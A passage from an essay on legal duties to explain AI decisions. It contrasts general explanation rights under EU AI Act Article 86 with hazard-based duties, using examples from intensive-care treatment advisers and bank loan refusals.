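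A patient harmed by the adviser would have no right to an explanation under Article 86, which covers only systems listed in Annex III. That list includes systems that assess emergency calls or prioritise emergency patients, but not those that advise on treatment in intensive care. Once the rules apply, a woman with asthma whom an emergency department sends home on a model's advice could ask what part the model played, but a man whose breathing tube was removed too early could not, although the model's advice may have been just as important. US device law gives neither patient this right.

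### The case for each kind of duty

The case for general duties is that people are owed reasons for decisions that change their lives, even when those decisions were safe. An applicant rejected by a bank may have suffered no injury that a safety engineer would list, but she still has an interest in knowing whether the bank used correct facts. An explanation can also help her exercise other rights, and the Austrian Social Ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) calls it "often the prerequisite" for claiming compensation or taking legal action. A general duty also does not depend on the developer's hazard list, which may be incomplete and which a careless company has an interest in keeping short.

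But an organisation can satisfy a general duty with an explanation that does no good. A bank's false reason for refusing a loan can sound clear and meaningful, and the applicant cannot check it. Explanations for clinicians can do more damage. In the earlier invented example, showing one with every output increased the total number of errors, and a law requiring an explanation on every screen would have had the same effect.

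Hazard-based duties direct effort to where it reduces harm. They let a team choose an alarm or a hard limit when that works better than an explanation, and they let an assessor ask for proof that the chosen control is effective. They fail when the analysis has missed the hazard. They also offer little to someone who has already been harmed, because an explanation then comes too late to prevent it.

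These arguments mostly concern different people. Developers and clinicians need explanations to prevent harm, so a hazard-based duty suits them better. The law should require evidence that an explanation improves their decisions before it requires the explanation. Patients and applicants need explanations to understand what happened and to object to it, whether or not a hazard analysis predicted that need. A general duty to give them explanations on request would be a fairly small burden, because only a few would ask.

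Such a duty should depend on how much the decision affected the person, which is a reason to extend Article 86 to medical devices. A hospital does not have to wait for that change to answer a patient. If it stores the adviser's inputs and model version for investigators, as item F requires, it already has most of what it would need.
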